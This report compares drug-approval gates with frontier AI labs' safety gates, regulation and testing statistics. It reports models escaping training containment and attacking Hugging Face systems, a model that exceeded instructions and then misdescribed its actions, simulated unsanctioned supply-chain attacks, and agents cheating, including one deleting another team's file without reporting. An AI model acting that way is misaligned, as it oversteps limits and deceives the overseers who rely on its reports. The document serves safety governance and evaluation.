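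OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company acknowledged they would block some software repair work. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra later in September.

### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training environment contacted an outside chatbot service, although OpenAI had meant to cut it off from the internet. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that the new monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. That was well within the 30-minute target for alerts that OpenAI had set in August. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch failed.

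The pause covered OpenAI's newest models in development and left ChatGPT and other products running. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day pause, so the pause began around the day of the incident. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September.

News reports differ on the cause of the pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects it with agents' unexpected activity on government websites, which OpenAI had also disclosed. TechSpot's account has better evidence because it relies on OpenAI's own incident report, which it says linked the pause to the events of 20 September.

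OpenAI abandoned the training run involved. It had already penalised the model for this kind of escape during that run, so it planned to start a new one with more alignment measures. It also moved training and testing offline and had its strongest models look for ways through the new barriers, as it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

The incident came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. In August the company wrote that its new network controls were designed so that no single breach would give a model access to the internet. Whether or not the agent belonged to the restarted run, OpenAI had allowed training to continue in an environment less isolated than it believed. In drug development terms, this was a wrong pass, although monitoring caught the incident quickly.

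While the pause was still in force, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that tests showed the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then inaccurately describe what it had done.

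After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised that bad behaviour such as deception or unreliability could block a release, and GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear example of this. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the company has not published that standard.

### How much OpenAI had planned

Only the decisions about Astra's cyber ability followed a threshold that OpenAI had written down in advance, and the earlier Hugging Face incident may have made that threshold easier to act on. OpenAI was already rebuilding its research systems when the test results arrived, so it would have had to delay some of the work anyway. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the incident had changed how AI labs thought about scaling safely. It is therefore impossible to know whether OpenAI would have acted as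 firmly on the threshold alone.

The Hugging Face incident also exposed a problem with the threshold, which was based on a model's capability. Astra, the first model OpenAI designated as Critical, was not involved. The models that were involved had no Critical designation, so the framework's strictest development rules did not apply to them. Both pauses followed failures of containment, and a less capable model in a poorly isolated environment can do more damage than a more capable one that is fully isolated.

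Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta also found models escaping test environments, and that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests. According to 北京商报, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three escapes, or about one in 47,000 runs. If escapes were spread evenly, a lab that tried 1,000 runs before starting a larger programme would have a 2% chance of seeing one. Labs can use a gate before training to check that the barriers and monitors are in place, but they still have to watch the runs themselves.

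The framework offered even less guidance for the September pause. It required OpenAI to review its safeguards if the company found evidence that they weren't working, but didn't specify when to stop training. The August monitoring rule required staff to pause a suspicious activity, not all frontier training. OpenAI chose to pause all frontier training, then worked out the conditions for resuming. A company can plan for incidents, though, by deciding in advance which events will stop which work and what it must fix before resuming.

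### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argue that a lab should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

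The fullest news account, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes three subjects that the document should cover:

- **Alignment training.** The team checks its training data and scoring systems for faults that reward bad behaviour, and looks for signs that the model recognises tests and acts differently in them.
- **Containment.** The team protects both the model's isolated environment and the research systems around it, keeps attacking them to find weaknesses, and stores records that nobody can alter.
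- **Monitoring.** The system must catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

Someone else on the team then writes a dissent report, looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond to it. The reviewers include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and any incidents, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews.

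Suppose each of three reviewers would veto 60% of unsafe runs and 10% of safe ones (these numbers are invented). If they judged independently, at least one would veto 94% of the unsafe runs, but also 27% of the safe ones. In practice, all three read the same safety case and may miss the same flaw, so they would catch fewer unsafe runs than that. The dissent report could help by giving them evidence that the training team did not choose.

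The guidelines also cover the situation OpenAI had faced eight days earlier. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company should immediately start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, it should investigate the cause and publish its findings.

OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and they do not specify how a veto fits with the 2025 framework, which leaves all final decisions to the chief executive or his designee. A revised framework could clarify this. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet new laws, but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. It promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework, and in September it was working on a framework to formalize the new practices. By early December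 it did not appear to have published either, so it seems to have designated its first Critical model under the existing Preparedness Framework, which it had expected to update beforehand.

OpenAI has continued to strengthen its safeguards. On 18 November it described its protections during research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models offline, training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

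The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, a little over half of Anthropic's planned six-week delay, although they covered different work. OpenAI says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it now wants other labs to accept the same limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises its proposal for a series of common thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet proposed an exact threshold or explained how a lab would pass the check.

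## Where drug development and AI development differ

AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Lilly changed their gates mainly to stop wasting their own money. The FDA could already veto dangerous drugs, so the companies did not have to redesign their gates to keep those drugs off the market. Frontier AI labs also run internal gates, but no regulator has a similar veto, so a lab's own gates have to protect the public as well as the company.

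### Who pays for a wrong pass

A drug company that takes a weak drug into Phase III loses about $89 million on the trial. Patients lose too, but the company's own loss is enough to make it want better evidence. Once a team at AstraZeneca knew a drug would fail, stopping it was also the profitable choice.

A lab can know that a model is risky and still expect to profit from releasing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release is worth $2 billion to the lab but could cause an accident costing $500 billion, of which the lab could pay only $50 billion before going bankrupt. Ignoring the benefits to users, society would be better off if the lab held the model back whenever the chance of the accident is above 0.4%, but the lab would expect to lose money by releasing it only if the chance is above 4%.

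Labs can lose customers, face lawsuits and damage their reputations when they make mistakes. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, partly because anyone could see the fault. These consequences give labs the least incentive to prevent rare and enormous harms, which are the ones their safety policies cover. Fines add little incentive, since New York's new AI law, for example, allows up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company in its strictest category. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that rich technology companies just budget for fines, whereas a drug company that angers the FDA puts its next product at risk.

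### Proving a benefit and ruling out a harm

After the first human trials, most drug gates depend on whether the drug works. A badly run Phase III trial will probably fail to show a benefit, so the FDA will reject the drug, whereas a badly run AI safety test will probably find no harm, so the model will pass. Labs can correct for this by requiring a positive argument that the model is safe, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do, but the argument still needs evidence.

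Even large samples can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, and a million simulated conversations can fail to reveal a harm that would occur every day after release. People also try to get around a model's safeguards and keep trying after release, whereas nobody tries to make a drug's side effects worse.

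The FDA weighs harm against benefit, so it accepts side effects from a cancer drug that it would never accept from a headache pill. AI Now wants regulators to do the same for AI, and complains that policymakers have concentrated on risk without asking developers to prove that their systems work. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, similarly calls protection against catastrophe acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing harm against benefit is harder for AI than for drugs, because a patient who takes a drug's risks also gets its benefits, while someone killed by a weapon that a model helped to build may never have used the model.

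### No agreed final trial

Before a drug's main trials, FDA staff and the company agree on an endpoint, the measured result that will count as success. When the real outcome would take too long to measure, they may accept a substitute such as tumour size. Researchers also know where to look for harm. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that doctors have long experience of measuring liver damage from drugs and know what it leads to.

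A general-purpose model has no single stated use, and its developer seldom makes a claim specific enough to test. Labs can still run randomised trials, as OpenAI did when it A/B tested its GPT-4o update. That test failed because thumbs-up ratings were a bad endpoint, so labs mainly need better endpoints to catch common faults. Randomisation doesn't help with catastrophes, because a pandemic started by someone in the test group would spread to the control group.

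That leaves tests of imagined scenarios, which Carpenter and Ezell compare to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Regulators ran such tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but they never assumed a severe enough fall in house prices.

A drug also stays the same after the trial, but developers and their customers keep changing models through further training, new instructions and new tools. Any of these changes can alter the risk. Carpenter and Ezell see two problems for a regulator: deciding when a modified model counts as a new product and whether evidence about one version applies to another.

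### Years per drug, weeks per model

A drug takes about ten years to develop, and the FDA's review of the finished drug takes six to ten months. On 18 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. At that pace, a lab would release another 15 to 25 models in the time the FDA takes to review one drug. Many would be variants of one generation, so a regulator could examine the first one thoroughly and check the others only for changes, provided it could tell which changes mattered.

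Frequent releases also give a gate more chances to fail. A lab that releases four models every seven weeks makes about 30 release decisions a year. If each decision had an independent 1% chance of being a serious mistaken approval, the chance of at least one in a year would be 26%. For a drug company that launches two products a year, the chance would be 2%.

The speed of AI development lets labs improve their gates for common faults much faster than drug companies can. AstraZeneca had to wait years to learn whether its new gates chose better drugs, while OpenAI could compare its forecasts of common misbehaviour with the results of four releases in eight months. Labs get no such feedback on rare disasters, and slow studies may be out of date when they finish, as happened with Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological weapons.

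### Danger before release

A drug that a company abandons is unlikely to hurt anyone, but an abandoned model is still a file that someone could steal. A model can also do damage during training, when no customers are using it. OpenAI's models broke into some of Hugging Face's systems during internal tests.

A lab that had copied only the drug industry's last gate, at the point of sale, would have acted too late to prevent that. The closest equivalent to an earlier gate in drug development is the FDA's 30-day review before the first human trial, when a new drug is about to expose people to danger for the first time. For a model, that moment may come when the lab first gives it tools, a network connection or access to research systems.

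### Approval by an outside regulator

*The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped create modern AI, wants an approval system like the FDA's. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The testing and the veto strengthen each other. A company tests more carefully because the regulator sets a higher standard than the company would set for itself, and it behaves well because it will soon need approval for another product.

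They doubt that the conditions for this exist in AI yet. A drug regulator can identify the product and the company, see that tests are taking place and measure known dangers. An AI regulator might not know that a lab had trained a model, or what to test for. Even the FDA struggles to enforce some of its rules. Five years after it approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies. That record also supports AI Now's argument that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale.

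*Certified Safe* tries to deal with several of these problems by starting before training. The developer would have to forecast how the model will perform at set checkpoints, with a range of error for each. At every checkpoint it would test the model and compare the results with the forecast:

- If the results fall within the range, training continues.
- If they fall outside it, the developer has to revise its later forecasts, and faces stricter security if the new ones are much higher.
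- In an extreme case, such as a model that matches the best in the world a third of the way through training, the regulator could force a pause.

A developer that forecasts its model's abilities too low risks a pause, and one that forecasts them too high has to pay for safeguards it doesn't need, so developers have a reason to forecast accurately. But accurate forecasts of ability don't show how a model will behave, and a model could match every forecast and still escape from its test environment.

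The proposal covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so that the regulator doesn't have to examine harmless ones. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, or roughly 57 new ones a year. If ten people spent three months on each, the regulator would need about 140 reviewers. That looks manageable next to the more than 60,000 bank examiners whom Carpenter and Ezell count in American agencies, though the reviewers would need much rarer skills. The threshold may not last. *Certified Safe* notes that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. The regulator would also depend on results that a developer could falsify.

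AI Now thinks regulatory approval suits finished applications better than the general models they are built on. A regulator can ask whether a hiring tool works and treats applicants fairly, but it can't list everything a general model might do. For general models, AI Now suggests looking to financial regulation, and at least requiring developers to document how they made the models. It takes no position on whether AI needs a new agency. It also warns that the FDA depends on fees from the companies it reviews, and that AI mostly lacks the second check that doctors and insurers provide on drugs.

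AI Now is probably right about harms that arise from a particular use. But no application was involved when OpenAI's models escaped, and a stolen model would never go through approval for an application. Any outside gate for cyberattacks, sabotage and weapons has to apply to the model itself, and it would be more workable if it covered only those dangers. Cyberattacks are the easiest place to start, since OpenAI needed only 25 days to confirm that Astra had crossed the company's highest threshold.

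Carpenter and Ezell expect regulators to learn by starting with lighter rules. The United States regulated drugs after sale from 1906, required evidence of safety before sale from 1938 and added proof of effectiveness in 1962. They also address the worry that countries will compete by weakening their rules. Europe, they note, once regulated drugs more loosely than the United States and then moved towards the American standard. They admit that gradual learning has a serious flaw, because a catastrophe could happen before regulators have learned enough to prevent it, as the poisonings from Massengill's elixir did before the 1938 law.

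### What current laws require

None of the main AI laws in Europe or the American states requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model.

| Rule | What a large developer must do | Can an authority block a release in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Assess severe risks, decide whether they are acceptable and send a report to the EU's AI Office, normally by release | No approval step, but the European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
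| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with 72 hours to report incidents | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | No |

The reports that AI developers must publish can contain little detail. New York's law requires every frontier developer to publish items including a model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers have heavier duties, and in Illinois they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

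New York came closer to banning dangerous releases. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but that clause was removed in negotiations with the governor, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The clause would have made some releases illegal, but developers would not have needed approval before releasing a model.

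The state laws better address dangers that arise before release. California and New York define catastrophic risk to include risk from a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Illinois requires safety frameworks to cover internal use. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. A state could therefore learn about a danger early, but these laws give it no power to order a pause.

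Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, says the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements. A developer with a weak framework might therefore pass. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July, would go further by having licensed outside organisations assess whether the largest developers' safeguards are adequate.

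The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is reasonable while regulators are still learning what to test, but disclosing a risk doesn't make the developer pay for any harm that results.

### Federal pressure without a licensing law

The US government has restricted frontier models without a formal approval system. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, had suggested licensing models the way the FDA approves drugs, but CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the technology industry and other White House officials objected. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 instead told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary review. Under the review, developers can give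 the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 mainly to vetted organisations on 9 June. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), citing Axios, says that officials had asked the company to pause the release and it had declined. Three days later, after another company claimed to have broken through Mythos's safeguards, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic shut off access for everyone to be sure of complying. By November it was again offering a version of Fable to the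 public.

According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), two weeks after that order OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations vetted by the government, under pressure from the administration. So officials can sometimes hold back a release in advance even though no AI law gives them a veto.

The legal basis is doubtful. Just Security argues that compulsory approval would need authority from Congress, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reports that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, said in July that the administration would not require formal licences. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system.

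The government's approach lacks several features that make the FDA's gates work. The government has not published its framework, so outsiders can't tell which models it covers or what evidence would lead officials to hold one back. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approach "almost vibes-based" and blamed a failure to hire experts in advance. The FDA gives a company a known standard and a deadline, whereas Anthropic received an order three days after releasing its models.

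## A sequence of gates for a frontier AI lab

Until governments publish a standard for frontier models, each lab has to write its own. The six gates proposed below are based on the experience of the drug companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. No lab runs the whole sequence. Each gate comes before a step that gives a model more opportunity to cause harm.

| Gate | Question | Evidence | Needed for a go |
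|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Can the lab contain, watch and stop the strongest model the run is likely to produce? | Forecasts from smaller runs, attacks on the isolated environment, shutdown drills | No known route to the internet, a shutdown that works in every drill, security that suits the top of the forecast range |
| At checkpoints during the run | Is this still the model the lab prepared for? | Ability tests at preset points, monitoring alerts | Results inside the forecast range, no unexplained serious alert |
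| Before internal use | Could the model do serious damage with the access that staff would give it? | Tests of sabotage and concealment, cheating rates, planted misbehaviour for the monitors to find | Cheating below a set limit, and either too little ability to do serious damage or monitors that catch nearly all planted attempts |
| Before limited outside access | Is the model safe enough for known users whom the lab can cut off? | Full tests of dangerous abilities, attacks on the safeguards, simulated conversations | Each capability threshold clearly not reached, or matched by working safeguards |
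| Before general release | Is the remaining risk acceptable if anyone can use the model? | A safety case, the record from limited access, an outside review | Common failures below their limits with 95% confidence, no serious objection from the reviewer left unanswered |
| After release | Do the reasons for releasing the model still hold? | Misbehaviour in real use, incidents, newly discovered abilities | Rates within their limits, no change that undermines the safety case |

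AstraZeneca's rule for early trials had three outcomes: go, consider and stop. A lab has more choices because it can limit who uses a model and what the model can access. At each gate, the lab can go ahead, restrict the model, pause to fix it or stop.

| Gate | Who decides | If the evidence is unclear | Restrict | Hold and repair | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | The heads of research and safety, who must agree | Do a smaller run first | Train without tools | Fix the barriers | Cancel the run |
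| At checkpoints | Safety staff on duty can pause, and the two heads decide whether to resume | Save the model and pause | Remove tools | Find the cause | Abandon the run |
| Before internal use | The two heads | Let a small group test it on isolated computers | Forbid unattended work | Retrain | Lock the model away |
| Before limited outside access | A release committee with members from outside the model's team | Admit outside testers only | Switch off some abilities | Strengthen safeguards | Cancel outside access |
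| Before general release | The chief executive and a board committee | Stay at limited access | Reserve some abilities for vetted users | Repair and retest | Cancel the release |
| After release | Staff on duty can restrict, and the release committee decides the rest | Switch off the affected feature | Limit features or users | Return to the previous model | Withdraw the model |

OpenAI had no rule for unclear evidence when it released the GPT-4o update. In this sequence, when the evidence at a gate is unclear, the lab takes a safer step that may also supply the missing evidence. For example, a smaller training run improves the forecast for the larger one.

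The gates include shutdown drills because OpenAI's kill switch failed in September 2026, and forecast ranges because *Certified Safe* proposes them. They also include a check on monitors, since a lab can't otherwise tell whether a monitor raised no alarms because the model is safe or because the monitor missed something. Each gate should also add a new kind of evidence, so that it can catch problems the earlier gates would miss.

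The order can vary. Staff often use early versions while training continues, so a version may reach the internal-use gate before the last checkpoint. A lab that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them, so most of the final gate no longer applies. It should therefore judge the release as if users had already removed every safeguard.

### What labs already do

Twenty companies have promised to publish policies on severe risks from AI, and twelve had done so by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares those twelve policies.

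| Part of the policy | Companies that have it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 |
| Some form of oversight | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Set times for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

The last row matters because a lab that tests a model without good tools, or allows it only one attempt, may wrongly conclude that the model is below a threshold. The count for halting development is also out of date because it includes an Anthropic policy that promised to stop, which the company has since replaced.

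Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has many of the parts of a gate. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm, and lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe harm. Early warning tests have alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. A model at a critical level needs a safety case before external release.

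Most of these requirements apply late. Google DeepMind must complete the full assessment before the first external release, and it can skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as a release to a few trusted testers. For models that pose a misuse risk, the company requires safeguards for external release but not for internal use or further development. It does review high-risk internal uses of models that could undermine human control or greatly accelerate AI research. Security requirements also apply during development, though the company may accept a lower level of security than it recommends, for instance if competitors protect similar models no better.

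Under the framework, Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment for a new version only if it is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the case for releasing it. This saves work, but it would not have triggered a full assessment of the GPT-4o update, which changed the model's manner more than its abilities. A lab needs to repeat its behaviour tests even when an update makes the model no more capable.

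The threshold for concealment handles uncertainty well. A model reaches it when Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control without further safeguards, so doubt leads to more safeguards. The decision-making is harder to judge, because Google DeepMind does not name the "appropriate governance function" that gives approval. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update's governance section thin and notes the reliance on internal judgement.

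The next table compares the proposed gates with the practices of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The last column lists parts of the gates that seem to be missing from all three companies' published policies.

| Gate | Already in use or announced | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | OpenAI's guidelines call for safety documentation before frontier reinforcement learning continues | A pass mark for containment and shutdown drills |
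| At checkpoints | OpenAI pauses suspicious activity if staff can't explain a serious alert within 30 minutes | A published forecast range that pauses the run if the model leaves it |
| Before internal use | Google DeepMind reviews some high-risk uses, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before using new frontier models in research | A numerical limit on misbehaviour in tests |
| Before limited outside access | All three test for dangerous abilities | A minimum number of trials |
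| Before general release | Google DeepMind requires safety cases at critical levels | A numerical limit on the chance of severe harm, and an outside reviewer who can hold the release |
| After release | All three monitor use and can restrict a model | Misbehaviour rates that trigger a restriction automatically |

### Capability thresholds, risk thresholds and safety cases

A capability threshold is the easiest of these to test. Long before anyone uses a model to attack a hospital, the lab can measure whether it finds software flaws. The European Union's Code of Practice asks developers to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. That should make a company plan for the next tier before its model gets there. OpenAI, by contrast, designated its first Critical model before it had published a standard for Critical models.

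But capability is only part of the risk. The models in the Hugging Face incident did damage without being designated Critical. Tests can also leave it unclear whether a model has reached a capability threshold, as Anthropic found with biological weapons.

A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, observed that AI companies did not seem to use such thresholds, and drew on other industries to work out how they could. A company can compare its estimate of a model's risk with the limit. It can also use the limit indirectly, for example by setting a capability threshold at the level of ability that would push the risk too high.

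*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative limit under which a system is unacceptable if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million a year or more. The public can debate a limit stated this way, and it applies equally to a stolen model, an escaped model and a misused chatbot, but the risk is hard to estimate.

A lab might estimate that five people a year seriously try to use its model to kill at least 1,000 people, that one in 1,000 gets past the safeguards, and that one in 100,000 of those succeeds because of the model's help. The chance of such an attack would then be one in 20 million a year, which is within the limit. If each estimate is ten times too low, the chance is one in 20,000 a year, which is 500 times the limit.

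Some of these estimates can be checked. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports a November 2026 contest in which 1,179 of 4,508 participants (26%) broke models' safeguards at least once. Using 26% instead of one in 1,000 raises the estimated risk to 130 times the limit. Getting one prohibited answer in a contest is far short of building a weapon, so 26% is too high, but the result suggests that one in 1,000 is too low.

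A safety case is a way to join such evidence into an argument. Buhl and colleagues give it four parts:

- **Scope.** The developer states which system the case covers, who can use it and under what conditions.
- **Objectives.** These say what "safe enough" means, for instance a risk threshold.
- **Arguments.** The developer explains why the system meets the objectives, starting from the assumption that it is unsafe.
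- **Evidence.** Test results, expert judgements and other material support each step.

In their example, the developer argues that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The case includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, and for some further training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer has to write a new case. For a more capable model, the developer would have to argue that the safeguards work or that the model will not use its dangerous abilities.

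Safety cases grew out of safety engineering. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics of fixed design rules argued that companies could follow the rules without examining whether the whole system was safe. Safety cases are more flexible, which suits AI, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they can give false assurance. A good case is hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly believe in the method, but there is little empirical evidence that it works.

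A lab can use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs closer examination, together with a risk threshold that sets how safe the model has to be. The safety case then has to show that the evidence meets that standard. At the early gates, when the lab knows least about the model, it will have to rely mainly on capability forecasts and containment.

### How many trials a gate needs

Many gates depend on a test in which the model did not fail. If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n trials without a failure, the lab can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n.

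| Limit on the failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

By the same arithmetic, a lab would have to watch 30 million copies of the situation for a year each to establish Buhl and colleagues' limit of one catastrophe in ten million years by testing. No test could do that, so a lab can only support such a limit by argument.

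A rule that allows no failures can also reject good models. In the next table, the limit is a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and the lab either runs 30,000 trials and allows no failures or runs 92,000 and allows up to four.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 30,000 trials | Chance of passing with 92,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 22% | 51% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% | Over 99% |

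Both designs pass a model at the limit only 5% of the time. The larger test holds back far fewer models that are safer than required, and these mistakes are expensive when a release is waiting. The lab must set the numbers of trials and permitted failures in advance. If it keeps adding trials until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

These numbers assume that the trials resemble real use and that each one adds information. If a lab runs 100 prompts 300 times each, it has 30,000 trials, but a model that always answers a prompt the same way gives only 100 independent results. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could still be 3%.

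A clean result also applies only to the kind of situation tested. When OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, its Astra model never attacked surrounding systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) then ran its own simulations before the public release, with the model's cyber safeguards off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between these results is a strong reason to let outsiders design some of the tests before general release.

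Failures that the lab's grader misses also make the measured failure rate too low. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, 30,000 trials with no detected failures show a rate below 1 in 8,000, and the lab would need 37,500 to reach 1 in 10,000. AISI treats the cheating rates in one of its studies as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a partial remedy by planting loopholes in programming tasks so that software can automatically detect whether a model has used them, but this doesn't help with loopholes that nobody planted.

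### A 1% limit on cheating

Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if it satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, or if it crosses a boundary it should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

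The December 2026 results cover 20 models. Each model's score is the share of its runs that involved cheating, averaged across 25 scenarios. Suppose a lab gives a model unattended work only if its cheating rate is below 1%.

| Model | Measured cheating rate | Result under a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Unclear |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Unclear |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | Above the limit |
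| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Above the limit |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Above the limit |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | Above the limit |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Above the limit |

Astra's score is under 1%, but the test is too small to show that its true rate is also under 1%. Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which implies at least 125 runs per model. If Astra cheated once in 125 runs, its score would be 0.8%, but its true rate could be as high as 3.7%. The real number of runs is probably larger, since 125 equally weighted runs can't produce a score of 1.1%. But even if Astra cheated twice in 250 runs, its true rate could be as high as 2.5%.

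A lab needs much less data to show that a model fails when its results are well above the limit. The published range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model fails even at the lower end.

If Astra's true rate is 0.8%, a lab would need around 7,000 runs to show that it is below 1%, because the two numbers are close. A model that cheats in one run in 1,000 would have a 74% chance of passing a test that requires no cheating in 300 runs. Improving a model can therefore take less work than proving that a borderline one is good enough.

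Sample sizes in this field are still small. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026), AISI ran 475 cybersecurity tests on each of five models, and all five attempted to cheat. If a model had never cheated in 475 runs, that would have shown only that its cheating rate was below about 0.6%.

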